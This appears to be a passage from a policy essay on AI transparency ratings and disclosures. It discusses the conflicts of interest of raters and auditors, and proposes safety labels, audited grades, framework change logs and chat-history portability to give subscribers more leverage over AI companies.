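One rating based on tests of the products themselves seems to have led companies to improve them. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for other groups. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2018. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and the other two companies had also improved a lot. Amazon, which wasn't in the first test, had an error rate of 31.4%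 for the same group. The auditors ran the same test on the products both times, so a company couldn't improve its score just by publishing more.

Far fewer AI companies agreed to submit reports to Stanford in 2025 than in 2024. Among the six companies Stanford has rated every year, OpenAI fell from second place to the bottom two, yet ChatGPT's audience kept growing. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Even a low ranking may not worry xAI, which stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey.

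Companies that sell mainly to businesses are more open than the rest, and the gap is widest on what goes into a model. Stanford CRFM found that business-focused developers earned about five times as many points in that area as the others. IBM and Writer, both in this group, were the only companies to improve significantly in 2025. Their customers may be asking for this information, but probably because they worry more about copyright claims over training data than about engineered pandemics.

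The Future of Life Institute found that safety frameworks had fuller texts but weaker pledges to pause. Ratings and laws have evidently made companies write more, but there is much less evidence that ratings have made them take fewer risks.

### Whose interests do these groups serve?

Consumers rely heavily on the other groups that act on disclosures. One reporter who notices a missing model card saves millions of users from checking for it themselves, and Bommasani and colleagues expect an index to help the press, lawmakers, investors and customers put pressure on companies. Consumers also give these groups some of their power, because companies have more to fear from bad press if readers might cancel their subscriptions.

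But they all have interests of their own. A business buyer may prefer an agent that finishes the job to one that stops to ask permission. Investors want growth. Experts often move between raters and the companies they rate, because few people have the skills. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 Stanford index, joined Google that October, after the team had finalised the scores, and had no further role in the project. An adviser to the Carnegie report on SB 53 now works at OpenAI, as Ziosi and her co-authors disclose. eWeek's publisher receives money from technology vendors. None of this proves bias, but customers should know about it.

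These groups may also ask about harms other than the ones consumers face. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic lists how AI could harm its shareholders but not how its products could harm everyone else. According to Chakravorti, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He too has a project to promote, since he wants Anthropic to file a separate "Public Risk Statement" that draws on cases like those in his own register of 103 AI risks.

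Consumers might not need to act on the disclosures themselves when the risk is catastrophic, because a subscriber mainly needs someone to prevent the disaster. Leaving it all to regulators, auditors and large buyers would be worse for harms such as overreliance, which users notice before investors do and which don't necessarily hurt sales.

### Four ways to give consumers more power

These proposals would each repair some of the five steps from disclosure to changed practice:

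| Proposal | Steps it would repair | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short safety label on the subscription page | Notice and understand; compare | Agreeing on the contents and keeping them current | Pass every item with weak tests |
| Audited grades | Disclose; compare | Auditors' time and access to confidential records | Pick a friendly auditor or narrow the audit |
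| Public log of framework changes | Disclose; notice and understand | A few hours' work per change | Call a weaker promise a clarification, or move it to another document |
| Easy transfer of chat history | Switch | Engineering work and protection against theft | Make exports slow or incomplete |

**A label** could be very short. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025) explains the company's High and Critical thresholds in one sentence. Choosing facts that a company can't easily inflate is harder. "Tested by outsiders: yes" would not distinguish three days of access from three months, so the label should state the number of days and whether testing finished before release. It could also say which thresholds the model has reached and when the company last weakened its framework.

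Audited grades would make those facts more trustworthy, and money isn't the main obstacle. Apollo will have six auditors working at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months in total. At an assumed $25,000 per person-month, that work would cost $600,000, a trivial amount for a company like Anthropic, which took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters more. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. Illinois could learn from this before its audits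 begin in 2028.

**A change log** is the easiest of the four to provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already includes one that goes back to September 2023, but subscribers have to look for it. A company could instead email them before a weaker version takes effect and let annual subscribers cancel for a refund. An outside body such as METR should decide which changes weaken the framework, because a company will usually prefer to call them clarifications.

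**Transferring chat history** helps only people who already want to leave, and it makes coming back just as easy. In the earlier example of a company with a million subscribers, one in ten got past each of three steps (learning, comparing and leaving), so the company lost 1,000 subscribers. If easier transfers doubled the share who left at the last step, it would lose 2,000. If a label instead got half of subscribers past the first step and half of those past the second, it would lose 25,000. With both changes, it would lose 50,000, or 5% of subscribers, which it would notice.

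Even then the company might not know why the customers had left, and none of the four proposals would give it a way to find out. The simplest remedy is a question on the cancellation page that lists "safety practices" among the reasons for leaving, along with a duty to publish the totals. A company could hide the option at the bottom of a long list, so the regulator should write the question.
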